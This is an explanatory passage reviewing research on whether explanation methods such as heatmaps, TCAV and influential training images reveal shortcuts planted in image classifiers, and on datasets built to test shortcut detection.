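
Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class. They compared networks that relied on a shortcut with normal networks, using three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of important pixels, TCAV, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

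Heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but neither was reliable for blur. When the researchers examined only images without the shortcut, none of the methods conclusively revealed it, partly because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. TCAV also gave similar results for both kinds of network when the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts.

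Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For dog photographs and the simplest gradient method, the similarity was 0.71 in networks that used the tag and 0.76 in networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

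| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The methods may have helped slightly even then, because people who saw heatmaps or TCAV gave the shortcut network a median rating one point lower than the normal network. Still, a rating of 3 is neutral and would probably not stop anyone from using the network.

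Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people fail to notice. They also objected that Adebayo and colleagues' measures use different units for different kinds of explanation, which makes them hard to compare. Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted shortcut and 100 that do not.
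2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of network produced each one.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

On simple images of shapes where the shortcut was a small square, the classifier was right about 80% of the time using heatmaps and 89% using influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the image contained neither the square nor its associated class, accuracy fell to 59% with heatmaps but only to 86% with influential training images.

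These results show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that anyone could use them to discover it. The classifier learned from many networks with the same shortcut, each labelled as relying on it or not. Someone examining a single network has no such examples and would already need to know the shortcut to produce them. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot see the information and call for new techniques to extract it.

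Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance clustering, class-wise components or searches for outlying units, which look across a whole dataset and so do not depend on a user happening to choose an image with the shortcut. These methods found the hummingbird feeders and the padding behind the aeroplanes without anyone specifying those shortcuts in advance, but we cannot tell from these successes how many others they missed.

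Datasets with planted shortcuts can help to measure how well a method locates shortcut features, because researchers know which feature it should find. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) introduced a medical example called Decoy DERM, in which each skin-lesion image has a small coloured patch added to a corner. The patch's colour is related to the diagnosis in training but not in testing, so a network that relies on the patch should do worse on the test images. The dataset is mainly for testing methods that teach networks to ignore irrelevant regions, but researchers could also use it to test methods for finding the patch.

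*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a planted shortcut back to the training images. Its test uses photographs of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch that the network may learn to associate with dogs. The researchers add the patch to test images of ships, find the ten training images that contribute most to the resulting errors, and measure how much of the strongest evidence in those images lies inside the patch. They also vary the share of training images that contain the patch.

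Both datasets use small, visible patches, which suit methods that highlight regions. A method that locates every planted patch could still miss shortcuts that cover the whole image, such as a red tint or scanner noise.
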